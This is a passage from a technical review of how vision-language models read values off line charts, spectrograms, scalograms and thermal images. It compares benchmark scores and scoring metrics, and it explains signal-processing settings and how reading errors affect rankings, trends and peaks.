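| 0, 50, 10, 50 | Peak 90 too low | 1 | 4 + 0 | 0.75 |
| 0, 50, 50 | Peak left out | 1 | 3 + 1 | 0.75 |
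| 0, 0, 50, 100 | Everything one step late | 2 | 3 + 2 | 0.60 |

Reading the peak as 90 or as 10 carries the same penalty as leaving it out. Shifting the whole series by one step carries a penalty of 2 regardless of the series' length, so it lowers the score a lot for a series of four points but only slightly for one of fifty, where the score would be 0.96.

A chart's score is the average score of its true series, with zero for any series the model missed. The benchmark score is the average over charts.

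### What 52.3% means

For a single series, a score of 52.3% means that roughly half of the points are within 1% of the axis range of their true values. It doesn't mean that the model got half of the charts right, or that half of its numbers are useless. Very different extractions can get the same score. Suppose a series has 100 points. A model that copies the first 52 perfectly and then stops scores 52%. So does a model that returns all 100 but puts 48 of them too high or too low by 2% of the axis range. The second extraction is accurate enough for most descriptions of the curve, while the first could miss the peak.

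Looser tolerances show roughly how far off the values were. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with high reasoning, the score rises from 52.3% to 62.1% when the tolerance is 2% of the axis range, 70.6% at 5% and 75.7% at 10%. Many of its errors were therefore small. But the model still falls almost a quarter short of a full score at 10%, a tolerance that would accept a reading of 70 kW for a true value of 80 kW on an axis from 0 to 100 kW.

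The score also leaves out two errors that matter in a written report. The formula contains no dates, so a model could give every value in the right order but label them all with the wrong year without lowering its score. The score also doesn't count extracted series that match no true series, so inventing an extra one doesn't lower it either.

### Where the points go

Berkane and Majumder split the lost score by cause. The general-purpose models lost the most to inaccurate values and missing data points, in proportions that differed between models. On the 900 charts with published data, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 27.5 percentage points to inaccurate values and 17.5 to missing data points, while GPT-5.2 lost 19.7 and 31.1. On the 100 hand-annotated charts, both models lost about 30 percentage points to inaccurate values but far fewer to missing data points (5.4 for Gemini and 12.3 for GPT-5.2).

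Length explains much of this difference. A tenth of the series in the larger set have more than about 1,300 points, compared with about 220 in the hand-annotated set, and models often cut long series short. Length may also explain why every model did worse on line charts than on bar charts. Gemini scored 47.5% on line charts and 72.7% on bar charts, but the line charts averaged 842 points and the bar charts 345. Gemini also scored much higher on charts from the US agency (58.7%) than on other charts (30.4%), but when Berkane and Majumder compared only series of up to 100 points, it scored slightly higher on the other charts (64.5% against 60.6%).

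### Reasoning and code tools

More reasoning helped only one model substantially. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 11.8 points, Qwen3-VL and Claude Opus 4.5 each gained about one, and GPT-5.2 lost 1.5.

Adding the code tool to high reasoning had similarly mixed effects. It raised Qwen3-VL's score by 2.0 points and GPT-5.2's by 0.9, but lowered Claude's by 1.5 and Gemini's by 4.3. It also nearly tripled the cost of running Claude. When the tool made results worse, the most common reason by far was bad cropping. A model would cut the chart into pieces that overlapped or left gaps, read each piece, and join the results into a table with duplicate or missing rows.

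Two opposite effects offset each other in Gemini's average. The tool raised Gemini's score on the hand-annotated charts from 56.9% to 69.4% but lowered it on the other 900 from 51.8% to 45.2%. A likely explanation for the drop is that long series need more crops, and the model can lose or repeat points at every join.

Reading one value is easier than recovering a whole curve, because a single crop only has to contain the mark and enough of the axis. That may partly explain why the coding agent Zhang and colleagues tested did so well on single values, though it also used a newer model and took about 26 steps per question. Among the answers it got within 5%, the median error was 0.39%.

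Code can also trace the entire curve, leaving the model to interpret the image. *KMGen* (2026) works this way on survival curves. A model counts the curves, notes the colours and other features, and chooses techniques from a toolbox. Ordinary code then erases straight reference lines, follows the pixels of each curve, and bridges the gaps in dashed curves so that the trace doesn't stop at the end of a dash.

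Ma and colleagues tested LinePilot, a tracer that doesn't use a vision-language model. It looks for pixels of a line's colour in each column of the image and links them into the path with the strongest support and the fewest jumps. On 2,980 synthetic line plots, the fully automatic version, which reads the axis labels with text recognition, produced a usable result for 38.2%. When a person marked the axis points on a subset of 60 plots, LinePilot produced a usable result for 93.3%. Both versions use the same tracing method, so most of the automatic version's failures probably came from reading the axes or picking out the line colours. Image width and resolution affected the automatic version significantly, but noise in the signal didn't. LinePilot also recovers only one path per colour, so it can't separate two overlapping lines of the same colour.

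### People and models on the same charts

On the 100 hand-annotated charts, the two annotators' versions of the same chart had an average similarity of 90.9%. The best model configuration, Gemini 2.5 Pro with high reasoning and code, reached 69.4% against the human annotation. GPT-5.2's best result was 50.0%, Claude Opus 4.5's was 41.4% and Qwen3-VL's was 37.3%.

The figure for people measures agreement between the two annotators rather than accuracy, because these charts have no published data to check against. A mistake that both annotators made would not lower their score. They also had a digitising tool and plenty of time. Almost all their disagreements were about an extra or missing point at the start or end of a series, and they never disagreed about which series was which.

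Agreement between people also fell with length, from 98.7% on series of up to 20 points to 81.7% on series of more than 100. A model as accurate as one careful annotator would therefore still appear to lose almost a fifth of the score on long series. The average gap of about 21 points between people and models is too large for this to explain, since people read the same long series.

### Scores that ignore order

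Most chart tests use a different kind of score, commonly Relative Mapping Similarity (RMS). RMS treats a table as an unordered collection of entries, each with a series name, a time label and a value. An entry gets credit only if both its labels and its value match. In one of Berkane and Majumder's examples, GPT-5.2 read the values correctly but dated them a day off, and it scored 46.5% on RMS and 95.2% on EpiCurveSimilarity. In another, Gemini extracted a curve perfectly but used different column headings, and its RMS was 4.2%.

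The choice of score changes which model ranks first. The table below also includes dynamic time warping (DTW), which keeps the points in order but allows one point to match several.

| Model, high reasoning | RMS | DTW | EpiCurveSimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.5% | 72.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.6% | 65.8% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.8% | 62.4% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 18.0% | 52.2% | 27.5% |

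RMS ranks Claude first, with less than five points between the best and worst of the four. Berkane and Majumder conclude that RMS ranks the wrong model first. They are right if a user can easily correct a shifted time axis and the goal is to recover the curve's shape, because RMS penalizes shifts too heavily. Their conclusion is less clear for a report of when cases peaked, because a date that is off by one day is wrong, and EpiCurveSimilarity is too lenient on such errors.

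Some scores also ignore the labels. *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) compared the set of numbers in each extracted table with the set of true numbers, at a 5% relative tolerance. Nine models released in 2025 and 2026 scored between 79.1% and 96.0% on six types of simple synthetic chart, and Gemini 3 Flash scored highest. The answer "100, 50, 0" would get a perfect score for the series 0, 50, 100, 50, because the measure ignores order and counts a repeated value once. The same answer would have an EpiCurveSimilarity of at most 0.4. Carstensen says explicitly that the measure shows whether a model read the right numbers, not whether it produced the right table. A model can therefore score highly on it and still recover a time series poorly.

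### From curve errors to totals and peaks

Berkane and Majumder also checked whether higher scores go with more accurate epidemic statistics. They computed the statistics for thousands of series extracted by the four general-purpose models, then measured the rank correlation between each score and the error in the statistics. A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher score always goes with a smaller error.

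| Statistic | Correlation with EpiCurveSimilarity | Correlation with DTW |
|---|---|---|
| Error in total count | −0.58 | −0.38 |
| Error in peak position | −0.51 | −0.15 |
| Error in peak size | −0.29 | −0.08 |
| Accuracy of growth during the rise | +0.19 | +0.08 |

The last row is positive because it measures accuracy instead of error. Accuracy here means how closely the extracted values follow the true ones on a logarithmic scale, up to the peak.

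DTW does worse because it has no penalty for missing points. If the true series is 0, 50, 100, 100, 100, 50 and the model returns 0, 50, 100, 50, DTW can match the single 100 to all three and count the extraction as perfect, even though the total has fallen from 400 to 200. EpiCurveSimilarity gives the same extraction a score of 0.67.

Even so, EpiCurveSimilarity is a poor guide to whether the size of the peak was read correctly, because the peak is usually one point among many. In a series of 100 points, misreading only the peak lowers the score by at most 0.01, even if the extracted value is half the true one. Totals depend on every point, so their accuracy follows the score more closely, and a good score is some evidence that a reported total is right. Each row missing before the peak moves the peak's position one place earlier.

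### Smoothed spikes and miscounted digits

*Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (He et al.) examines more closely which values go wrong. Its benchmark, ExChart-Bench, has 3,600 charts without printed values, including 700 line charts. Unlike EpiCurveBench, it gives the model a table with the headings and time labels already there, and the model fills in only the values. The model doesn't have to decide how many points there are, so the benchmark mainly tests how well it reads their values.

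The typical failures include several that would distort a report on a time series:

- On line charts with a sharp spike or drop, models tended to repeat the previous value or continue a smoother trend.
- When the axis labels were above about 100,000, models often miscounted digits, which can make a value ten times too large or too small.
- Bars of zero height often corrupted the value in question and the ones after it.
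- Values later in the table were less accurate than earlier ones.

He and colleagues suggest that models partly estimate each value from those they have already written. This would explain the growing errors and could also contribute to the smoothing. Smoothing out a spike barely changes the average error over fifty points, but the spike may be the one event the report should mention.

He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B first to give the coordinates of a single mark, using 80,000 synthetic images, and then to turn charts into tables, using 50,000 synthetic charts. Its average error, as a share of the largest value in each chart, fell from 16.01% to 4.87%. Every model in the comparison without this training had a higher error, including GPT-4.1 (7.49%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.72%).

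The gain on line charts is less impressive than it looks. The error fell from 22.40% to 7.93%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 4.35% without special training. Part of the drop also comes from better formatting, because the benchmark counts every value in an unusable table as 100% wrong, and the share of line charts with usable tables rose from 70% to 98%. The coordinate exercise doesn't seem to have helped with lines, since training on tables alone gave a lower error of 6.69%. The trained model also had an advantage over the others because the process that generated its training charts also generated the synthetic charts that make up 79% of the benchmark.

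He and colleagues don't consider the trained model reliable enough to work alone, so they had people correct its output. Their interface draws the extracted values on top of the original chart, and users drag misplaced points into position. Twelve participants needed an average of 31 seconds to check and correct a chart with six points and 33 seconds for one with fifteen. They spent most of that time marking the axes, which takes equally long regardless of the number of points. *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026) instead tries to reduce errors by combining repeated extractions.

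## Reading spectrograms and scalograms

Spectrograms and scalograms use colour instead of height to show magnitude. To report that a pump vibrates most strongly at 41 Hz, a model has to read a position, as it would on a line chart. If it also reports how strong the vibration was, it has to match a colour against a colour bar. Both numbers depend on the settings used to compute the image, which the image often doesn't show.

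### From signal to image

A spectrogram comes from the short-time Fourier transform, which slides a window along the signal and compares the stretch inside the window with waves of different frequencies. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use it in *TS-MLLM*, a system for industrial sensor data. For a signal x and a window w, the transform at time t and frequency f is

S(t, f) = ∫ x(τ) w(τ − t) e^(−2πifτ) dτ.

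The window is large around zero and falls to zero on both sides, so only the signal near time t counts. The exponential is a wave of frequency f. S is a complex number, and its size |S| shows how strongly that frequency was present around that time. The colours of a spectrogram usually show |S|² in decibels (dB), a logarithmic unit:

L = 10 × log₁₀(|S|² / reference).

An increase of 10 dB means ten times the power, and 3 dB means about twice the power.

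A scalogram comes from the continuous wavelet transform. A wavelet ψ is a short oscillation that fades out on both sides. The transform stretches it by a scale a, moves it to a time b, and measures how well it matches the signal there:

W(a, b) = (1/√a) ∫ x(t) ψ*((t − b)/a) dt.

The asterisk means the complex conjugate, which makes no difference if the wavelet is real-valued. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026), which applies the transform to signals inside language models, defines the scalogram as |W|². Hoßbach, Tovey and colleagues (2025) use |W| in *Deep Learning-Driven Peptide Classification in Biological Nanopores*. The difference matters on a linear colour scale, because doubling the signal's amplitude doubles |W| but quadruples |W|².

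The Fourier window has the same length at every frequency, while the wavelet gets shorter as the frequency rises. A scalogram can therefore show precisely when a sudden high-frequency knock occurs and still separate slow vibrations from one another. Wang and colleagues add scalograms to their spectrograms for this reason.

### One signal, many pictures

Suppose a sensor on the pump takes 1,000 samples per second. The length of the Fourier window then sets how finely the spectrogram can separate times and frequencies:

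| Window | Duration | Spacing of frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 samples | 0.1 s | 10 Hz |
| 1,000 samples | 1 s | 1 Hz |

If the pump vibrates at 40 Hz and 43 Hz, the short window merges the two vibrations into one band. The long window separates them but smears a 5-millisecond knock across a whole second. A model that reports "one vibration at about 40 Hz" may have read the short-window spectrogram correctly, even though the pump has two vibrations.

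Window length also affects magnitudes. Without a correction, doubling the window raises a steady tone by 6 dB and background noise by 3 dB, and barely changes the level of a short knock. Software can correct the scale to keep any one of the three constant, but the differences between them still change. With the longer window, the tone stands 3 dB further above the noise, although the pump is running as before. A steady tone can also appear too weak if its frequency falls halfway between two computed frequencies. The loss is 1.4 dB with the common Hann window, which fades in and out smoothly, and 3.9 dB with a window that cuts off abruptly.

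Scalograms have an extra step, because their vertical axis often shows scale instead of frequency. The conversion is

frequency = centre frequency of the wavelet × samples per second / scale.

The widely used Morlet wavelet has a centre frequency of 0.8125 in common software. At 1,000 samples per second, scale 20 corresponds to 0.8125 × 1,000 / 20 = 40.6 Hz. Larger scales mean lower frequencies, so a model that misreads the scale as 22 gets 36.9 Hz. The Mexican hat wavelet has a centre frequency of 0.25, so scale 20 corresponds to 12.5 Hz at the same sampling rate. If the plot and the user's question don't give both the wavelet and the sampling rate, any frequency the model calculates from the scale has no source.

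The factor 1/√a in the formula affects the colours by giving a steady 10 Hz vibration four times the value (6 dB more) of a 40 Hz vibration of equal amplitude. Some software divides by a instead of √a, which makes the two look equally strong. A sentence such as "the strongest vibration is at low frequency" can therefore depend on which scaling the software uses.

Near the start and end of a recording, part of the window or wavelet extends beyond the data, so the software has to fill in the missing values. It may use zeros, a mirror image of the signal, or the first and last values. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* uses the first and last values to avoid artificial jumps. The affected zone widens with scale. A Morlet wavelet fades to about 1% of its height at a distance of three times the scale. At scale 20, that is 60 samples, or 60 milliseconds.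 At scale 200, which corresponds to about 4 Hz, it is 600 milliseconds, so in a one-second recording every value in that row depends partly on the filled-in values. A bright patch at the edge may therefore be due more to those values than to the pump.

The last choice is how to colour the result. Software often sets 0 dB at the strongest point of each image. Two pumps can then both peak at 0 dB even if one vibrates with a hundred times the power of the other. A model that compares the two images can again read the labels correctly but wrongly report that the pumps vibrate equally.

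### Frequencies, peaks and bandwidths

PlotChain is the most relevant test for the frequency axis. Ravishankara generated 450 plots from known parameters, 30 in each of 15 families of engineering plots, and tested four models in January 2026. About 40% of the plots are clean, 30% have mild disturbances such as noise, and 30% have fewer visual aids or tighter axes. Many questions also require intermediate readings, such as the height of a peak, before the final answer.

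| Model | All answers | Intermediate answers | Final answers | Plots with every final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.4% | 76.5% | 83.1% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8% | 76.9% | 81.9% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.2% | 78.9% | 77.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4o | 61.6% | 68.3% | 57.0% | 32.4% |

The intermediate answers help separate errors in reading from errors in calculation. If a model reads both ends of an interval correctly but gives the wrong length, the error is in the calculation. GPT-4o trails Gemini by 8 points on intermediate answers and by 26 points on final ones, so most of its deficit arises after the first readings. Claude read the intermediate values slightly better than Gemini but did worse on the final answers. These scores support comparisons only between models, because the intermediate and final questions cover different quantities. Gemini scored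 higher on final answers than on intermediate ones, but this doesn't mean that it calculates better than it reads.

Accuracy varied widely between plot families. All four models read every resistance correctly from straight current-voltage lines, and they answered 72–90% of questions correctly on Bode magnitude plots. On Fourier spectra, which show strength against frequency for a whole recording, they scored 25–50%. The Fourier questions ask for the frequencies of the strongest and second-strongest peaks, so a model that always found the strongest peak and never the second would score 50%.

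Band-pass responses were the worst family, at 7–23%. A band-pass filter lets through frequencies around a resonance. The questions ask for the resonance and the bandwidth, which is the distance between the two points where the response is 3 dB below its peak. Subtracting one reading from the other magnifies the relative error. If the two points are at 900 and 1,100 Hz, the bandwidth is 200 Hz, but reading the upper point 2% too high, as 1,122 Hz, makes the bandwidth 11% too large.

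Ravishankara attributes the poor result to such compounding errors, but they can't fully explain it. No model got all the final answers right on any band-pass plot. If each plot has only the two final answers the paper lists, a score of 23% means the best model got one of them right on at most 46% of the plots and neither on the rest. It therefore missed the resonance, which is only the position of a peak, on more than half of the plots. The peak may have been too broad to locate, the logarithmic frequency axis may have caused errors, or the tolerance may have been too tight.

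One of the 15 families consists of spectrograms. Each contains a tone that switches from one frequency to another, and the model must give the two frequencies and the time of the switch. Results for this family appear only as a row in a heatmap, and the weak points identified in the text are band-pass responses and Fourier spectra. A high score on these spectrograms wouldn't show that a model can read their colours, because it only has to locate the bright band, not judge how bright it is.

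All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models are probably better at such plots. Surge AI's *Chartography* includes Bode plots, but its overall score can't show how much better newer models are because it also covers many other kinds of chart. When the recording is available, software can compute a spectral peak from it, so nobody has to read the peak off an image.

### From a colour to a magnitude

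To turn a colour into a magnitude, the reader first finds the matching colour on the colour bar. If the match lies at a fraction q of the way from the bottom to the top, the level is

L = L_bottom + q × (L_top − L_bottom).

On a colour bar that covers 70 dB, a small error in q makes a large difference to the power:

| Misjudged position on the colour bar | Error in level | Error in power |
|---|---|---|
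| 1% | 0.7 dB | factor of 1.2 |
| 5% | 3.5 dB | factor of 2.2 |
| 10% | 7 dB | factor of 5 |

A relative-error tolerance works badly for levels in decibels. If the true level is −60 dB, a reading of −57 dB has a relative error of 5% and passes a 5% limit, even though it implies twice the true power. The same 3 dB error at a true level of −10 dB is a relative error of 30%. An absolute tolerance in decibels treats both readings alike.

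The closest test of this skill uses thermal images, in which colour shows temperature. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on about 55,000 questions, some of which concerned 1,000 images of people with a known temperature at every pixel. Most of the recent open models read the numbers at the ends of the colour bar almost without error. Among the exceptions, InternVL3-8B dropped decimal points, turning 33.5 into 335, and MiniCPM sometimes added 200 to the true value.

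Models then had to state the temperature at given coordinates, at a point marked on the image, or averaged over a body region such as the forehead. The average errors were as follows.

| Reader | At coordinates | At a marked point | Over a body region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.94 °C | 1.86 °C | 1.47 °C |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.96 °C | 2.04 °C | 1.65 °C |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.47 °C | 3.26 °C | 2.32 °C |
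| Qwen A22 (235B) | 3.59 °C | 3.72 °C | 2.20 °C |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.21 °C | 2.88 °C | 2.14 °C |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on the tasks | 1.58 °C | 1.55 °C | 1.03 °C |
| People | not tested | 2.73 °C | 2.04 °C |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B read both ends of the colour bar with no measurable error but missed the temperature at a marked point by almost 3 °C on average, so its difficulty was in matching the colour or finding the point. Larger models did no better, as the row for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen shows, but training on the tasks nearly halved the error.

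Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate than people judging by eye, but its errors would be large on a spectrogram. An error of 1.86 °C is about 9% of a colour bar that covers 20 °C. The same fraction of a 70 dB colour bar is 6.5 dB, or a factor of 4.5 in power. Models can also guess some temperatures without reading the thermal image. Shrivastava and colleagues found that MiniCPM and InternVL3-8B sometimes ignored the image when asked about a body region and answered 37 °C, normal body temperature. That guess is never far off for a forehead, which may be one reason errors were smaller for body regions than for marked points. Errors on marked points are the better guide to how models would do on a spectrogram.

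Yang and Chen (2026), in *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up*, show more clearly what happens without a colour bar. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a method from psychology. The model saw one image, such as a line or a coloured square, and gave it a number of its own choosing. It then saw a second image of the same kind and gave it a number relative to the first. Yang and Chen fitted the answers to the formula

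answer = k × value^α.

If α is 1, doubling the value doubles the answer. For length, area, angle and the density of line patterns, α was between 0.985 and 1.001, so the answers were almost perfectly proportional to the values. For lightness it was about 0.88. For three common colour maps it was negative, from −0.53 for jet, a rainbow map, to −0.75 for Greys. With an exponent of −0.75, doubling the value lowers the answer by about 40%.

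GPT-5.5 had perceived the colours correctly. In a follow-up, Yang and Chen showed it colours from along each map and found that it had rated them using numbering systems from computer graphics. It rated the greys by grey level, from 0 for black to 255 for white. The Greys map runs from white for low values to black for high ones, so the order was reversed. It rated the jet colours by hue angle, which is 240 degrees for blue and 0 for red. Jet runs from blue for low values to red for high ones, so that order was reversed too. It also used hue angle for plasma, where the angle passes 360 degrees and restarts at zero partway along the map.

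This was a pilot with one model and 48 trials per kind of image, and it didn't include a version with a colour bar. It does show that when someone crops the colour bar off a spectrogram before uploading it, the model can still give a number for every colour, and may rank the quietest parts as the loudest.

With a legend, models do seem to use the order of the colours. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward AI-Friendly Cartography*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.5, on maps that colour each region according to its value. They kept the legend correct throughout and changed one aspect of the colours at a time:

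- Changing the hue hardly mattered. Average accuracy across the models stayed between 51.2% and 55.5% for all 18 palettes.
- Shuffling the colours, so that darker no longer meant more, made most models substantially worse, especially at comparing and ranking regions.
- Halving the differences in lightness consistently made models worse. Increasing the differences by half gave little further benefit.

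People averaged 94.8% on a sample of the questions, and shuffling lowered their accuracy only from 95.7% to 91.7%. The maps had four to seven distinct colours and the questions were multiple choice, so the study doesn't measure how precisely models read a continuous colour bar. But it suggests that a spectrogram for a model should use a colour map that gets steadily lighter or darker. Jet is brightest in the middle and dark at both ends, so it lacks the order the models relied on. It also makes sense to limit the colour bar to the range that matters. If the interesting levels span 30 dB, a 70 dB colour bar uses more than half its contrast on levels outside that range.

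Code can do this conversion far better than judging the colours by eye, by comparing a pixel with every step of the colour bar and taking the closest match. The colour bar must be in the image, and compression or blending between neighbouring pixels can still shift the match.

### Recognising a sound is different from measuring it

In several studies, models use a spectrogram to identify what made a sound instead of reading numbers off it. They do very poorly on speech. In *Seeing isn't Hearing*, Loakman, James and Lin (2025) had synthetic voices speak 4,068 English words and drew a spectrogram of each, with a range of 70 dB. Models saw spectrograms of held-out words, with or without the waveform, and chose each word from four options. One wrong option sounded similar to the right word, one sounded very different and one was in between.

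All six models scored around 25%, the score expected from guessing. They were open models from the Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA 1.6 and InternVL3 families, with 7 to 38 billion parameters. A trained phonetician, who co-wrote the study but had not seen the questions, got 75% of 100 examples right, so the images contained enough information for an expert. A speech recogniser given the audio transcribed 87.6% of the words exactly, without any options to choose from.

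Training the smaller models on such spectrograms raised their scores, but the trained models did about as well when Loakman and colleagues removed the images. They had learned to spot the likely answer from the options alone, because the wrong options had been chosen for their similarity or dissimilarity to the right one. In an early version of the test, models had scored 50% this way. Anyone who tests models on plots should also test them without the images, since a score can rise without any improvement in reading.

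The study didn't include the large commercial models, but an older experiment suggests that not all of them would fail. In *Vision Language Models Are Few-Shot Audio Spectrogram Classifiers*, Dixit, Heller and Donahue (2024) asked GPT-4o to sort spectrograms into ten classes, such as rain, a dog or a chainsaw. On 80 recordings, it got 27.5% right without examples (guessing would give 10%) and 73.75% with one well-chosen example per class, slightly above the 72.5% that three human experts got by combining their answers. It scored 59% on all 400 recordings, and only 14% with 50 classes.

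Dixit and colleagues also changed how they drew the spectrograms while keeping the recordings the same. A linear frequency axis raised the zero-shot score from 27.5% to 35%, and a lower image resolution reduced it to 20%. Adding a colour bar lowered it to 23.75%, a difference of only three answers out of 80, which could easily be chance. The experiment is too small to show which settings are best, but it is consistent with models being sensitive to how a spectrogram is drawn.

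Neither study tested whether a model can read values from the image. Recognising a vowel requires knowing which pattern of frequencies it produces, while reporting that a band lies at 500 Hz requires only the axis, so a model could be good at one task and bad at the other. In the experiment with GPT-4o, the model reached 59% on the standard images, even though they had no colour bar and nobody could have read a level in decibels from them.

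### Fault diagnosis from time-frequency images

The same distinction applies to systems that diagnose machines, where it is easier to miss because their reports contain measurements. *FaultGPT* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns vibration recordings from bearings into wavelet images and writes a diagnosis. A typical answer is that the inner ring has a fault 1 mm wide and 0.5 mm deep.

Those numbers are labels. The researchers took bearings with faults of known size and filled the size into a standard sentence for each training image. Widths include 1 mm and 2 mm, and depths include 0.5 mm and 1 mm. The system learns which kind of image goes with which sentence. No axis in the image shows the width of a crack, so the system can't have read the number off the plot. Finding out whether the system had learned a general relation between vibration and fault size would require testing it on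 sizes absent from the training data, such as 1.3 mm. A classifier would answer with one of the sizes from its training data, in a sentence that sounds just as exact.

Some of the scores also stay high when the fault size is wrong. The best version of *FaultGPT* had an accuracy of 78.6% on bearings from the researchers' own laboratory, but scored 94.8% on BLEU-1, a measure of how many words an answer shares with the reference. If the typical answer above gives the width as 2 mm instead of 1 mm, 16 of its 17 words (94%) are still right. Chen and colleagues also report a score for whether the fault's type and size match, which is more useful for judging the numbers.

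Training for classification can even make it harder for a system to learn to measure. Hoßbach and colleagues trained image classifiers on scalograms of electrical signals from single molecules and identified 42 peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, with an accuracy of 82%, 8.6 points better than the previous method on the same data. To make the classifiers more robust, the researchers randomly flipped some training images and cut out and enlarged parts of them. Flipping a scalogram upside down swaps high and low frequencies, and enlarging a part changes what each position on the axes means. Ignoring these changes is useful for a classifier, but a system that ignored them could not read correct values off the axes.

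The choice of wavelet also made little difference in two studies, but it matters when measuring a frequency. Hoßbach and colleagues found no clear advantage for any of the five wavelets they tried. In *FaultGPT*, the share of tokens predicted correctly varied only from 70.8% to 72.2% across four wavelets. But changing from the Morlet to the Mexican hat wavelet without adjusting the conversion would turn a measurement of 41 Hz into 12.5 Hz.

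Other industrial systems use images whose colours can't be converted back to values. In *TS-MLLM*, Wang and colleagues put a spectrogram, a scalogram and a third image that marks recurring states into the three colour channels of one picture. Each pixel's colour then mixes three quantities, so no single colour bar could decode it. This is reasonable for the system's purpose, which includes predicting how long a machine will last. The predicted number comes from patterns in earlier machines' data and doesn't appear in the picture.

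The successor system, *VLT* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), computes the minimum, maximum, mean, trend and several other statistics from the original signal and gives them to the language model as text. It uses the image only for patterns. A report writer could likewise have software provide every number and the vision-language model describe the shape of the signal.

### The missing test of scalogram magnitudes

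No published test appears to measure how accurately vision-language models read magnitudes from scalograms. Tests on thermal images come closest, but those images have no frequency axis, and people's temperatures are easy to guess without reading the image. PlotChain includes plots with a frequency axis, but none of its questions are about the level that a spectrogram's colours show.

Such a test would be easy to build. Researchers could generate signals with known tones and bursts, compute their scalograms, and ask for the level at marked points, the difference between two points, and the time and frequency of the strongest point. They should score the answers against the values the software plotted rather than the amplitudes of the original tones, because scaling and edge effects change those amplitudes before the model sees the plot. Separate questions about the original signal could test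 whether models recognise that a bright patch at the edge may be an artefact.

The test would also need comparisons that isolate the causes of errors. Showing the same levels as a line chart would reveal how much accuracy is lost when colours represent them. Changing the colour map, the range of the colour bar and the image size one at a time would show which of them matters. Scores should use decibels for levels and relative error for frequencies, with separate results for models that can measure pixels with code. A few images should have no colour bar, and the correct answer for those is that the level can't be read.

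## Judging trends, rankings and peaks

A report on the two office buildings can be useful even if every number in it is slightly off. If a model reads Building A's 80 kW peak as 78 kW and Building B's 62 kW peak as 64 kW, it can still correctly report that A peaked higher. Such a comparison stays correct as long as the gap between the values is large compared with the reading errors.

### How often errors reverse a ranking

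Take two true values with a gap d between them. Suppose each reading has a normally distributed error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of √(s² + s²) = s√2. The readings come out in the wrong order when the error in this difference outweighs the gap, which happens with probability

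P(reversed) = Φ(−d / (s√2)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. If s is 2% of the axis range, the formula gives these results:

| Gap, as a share of the axis range | Chance of reversal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 36% |
| 2% | 24% |
| 5% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

Longer rankings are more likely to contain an error. If ten values are spaced 5% of the axis range apart, at least one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order about 30% of the time.

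The size of a difference is harder to get right than its direction. On an axis from 0 to 100 kW, a model will almost certainly rank the two buildings' peaks correctly, since they are 18 kW apart. But the difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of 2.8 kW, so the model could easily report any gap from 12 to 24 kW.

The 0.02% in the table is too low for real models, which sometimes make much larger errors than a normal distribution predicts. If one reading in 50 comes from the wrong line, almost 4% of comparisons between two readings include such a mistake, however wide the gap.

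Errors often aren't independent either. A misread axis scale, for example, changes every value by the same percentage, so the order stays the same. If the errors in two readings have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their difference is s√(2(1 − ρ)). With a correlation of 0.5, the chance of reversing a 2% gap falls from 24% to 16%.

A bias that affects only one of the values does the opposite. Suppose the two values are in separate panels, and the model's readings in the panel with the lower value are all too high by 3% of the axis range. The model will then reverse a 2% gap 64% of the time. Averaging repeated readings makes this worse, because it removes the random errors and leaves the bias. Snapping to ticks also distorts comparisons. With ticks every 20 kW, 61 and 69 both become 60, while 69 and 71 become 60 and 80.

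### Trends tolerate more noise than peaks

A trend over many points is safer than a comparison of two, because independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose someone fits a straight line to n evenly spaced readings. The estimated rise from the first point to the last has a standard deviation of

s × √(12(n − 1) / (n(n + 1))).

For two points this is s√2, as before. If the true values rise steadily by a total of 2% of the axis range, and s is again 2%, the chance of getting the direction wrong falls quickly:

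| Points | Standard deviation of the estimated rise | Chance of the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8% | 24% |
| 24 | 1.4% | 7% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

A vision-language model may not combine the points this well. If it partly bases each value on the ones before it, as He and colleagues suspect, errors in neighbouring values are correlated and cancel out less. The formula also covers only reading errors. Judging whether a rise in the data is more than chance requires a separate statistical test.

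The time of a peak can be much less certain than its height. Suppose Building A uses 79 kW at 13:00, 80 kW at 14:00 and 79 kW at 15:00. With an error of 2 kW per reading, the highest of the three readings falls on the wrong hour 52% of the time, though the reported height is usually close. A sharp spike doesn't have this problem, but missing points can still shift its position, as they did in the epidemic curves.

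### Tests of time-series judgement

*TS-Skill*, from May 2026, tests claims of this kind, but not whether a model can read them from an image alone. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Skill*, wrote 3,000 questions about synthetic time series and sorted them by the skills they require:

- Choosing the time scale, for example to spot a brief spike that a daily average would hide.
- Finding the right interval, such as the period just before an event.
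- Combining intervals, for example to count events or find the day with the highest total.

The vision-language models received the line plot and every timestamp and value as text. The scores below are for four-option questions that need only one skill. They are F1 scores averaged over the options, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Input | Time scale | Finding an interval | Combining intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
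| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Numbers and plot | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | Numbers and plot | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
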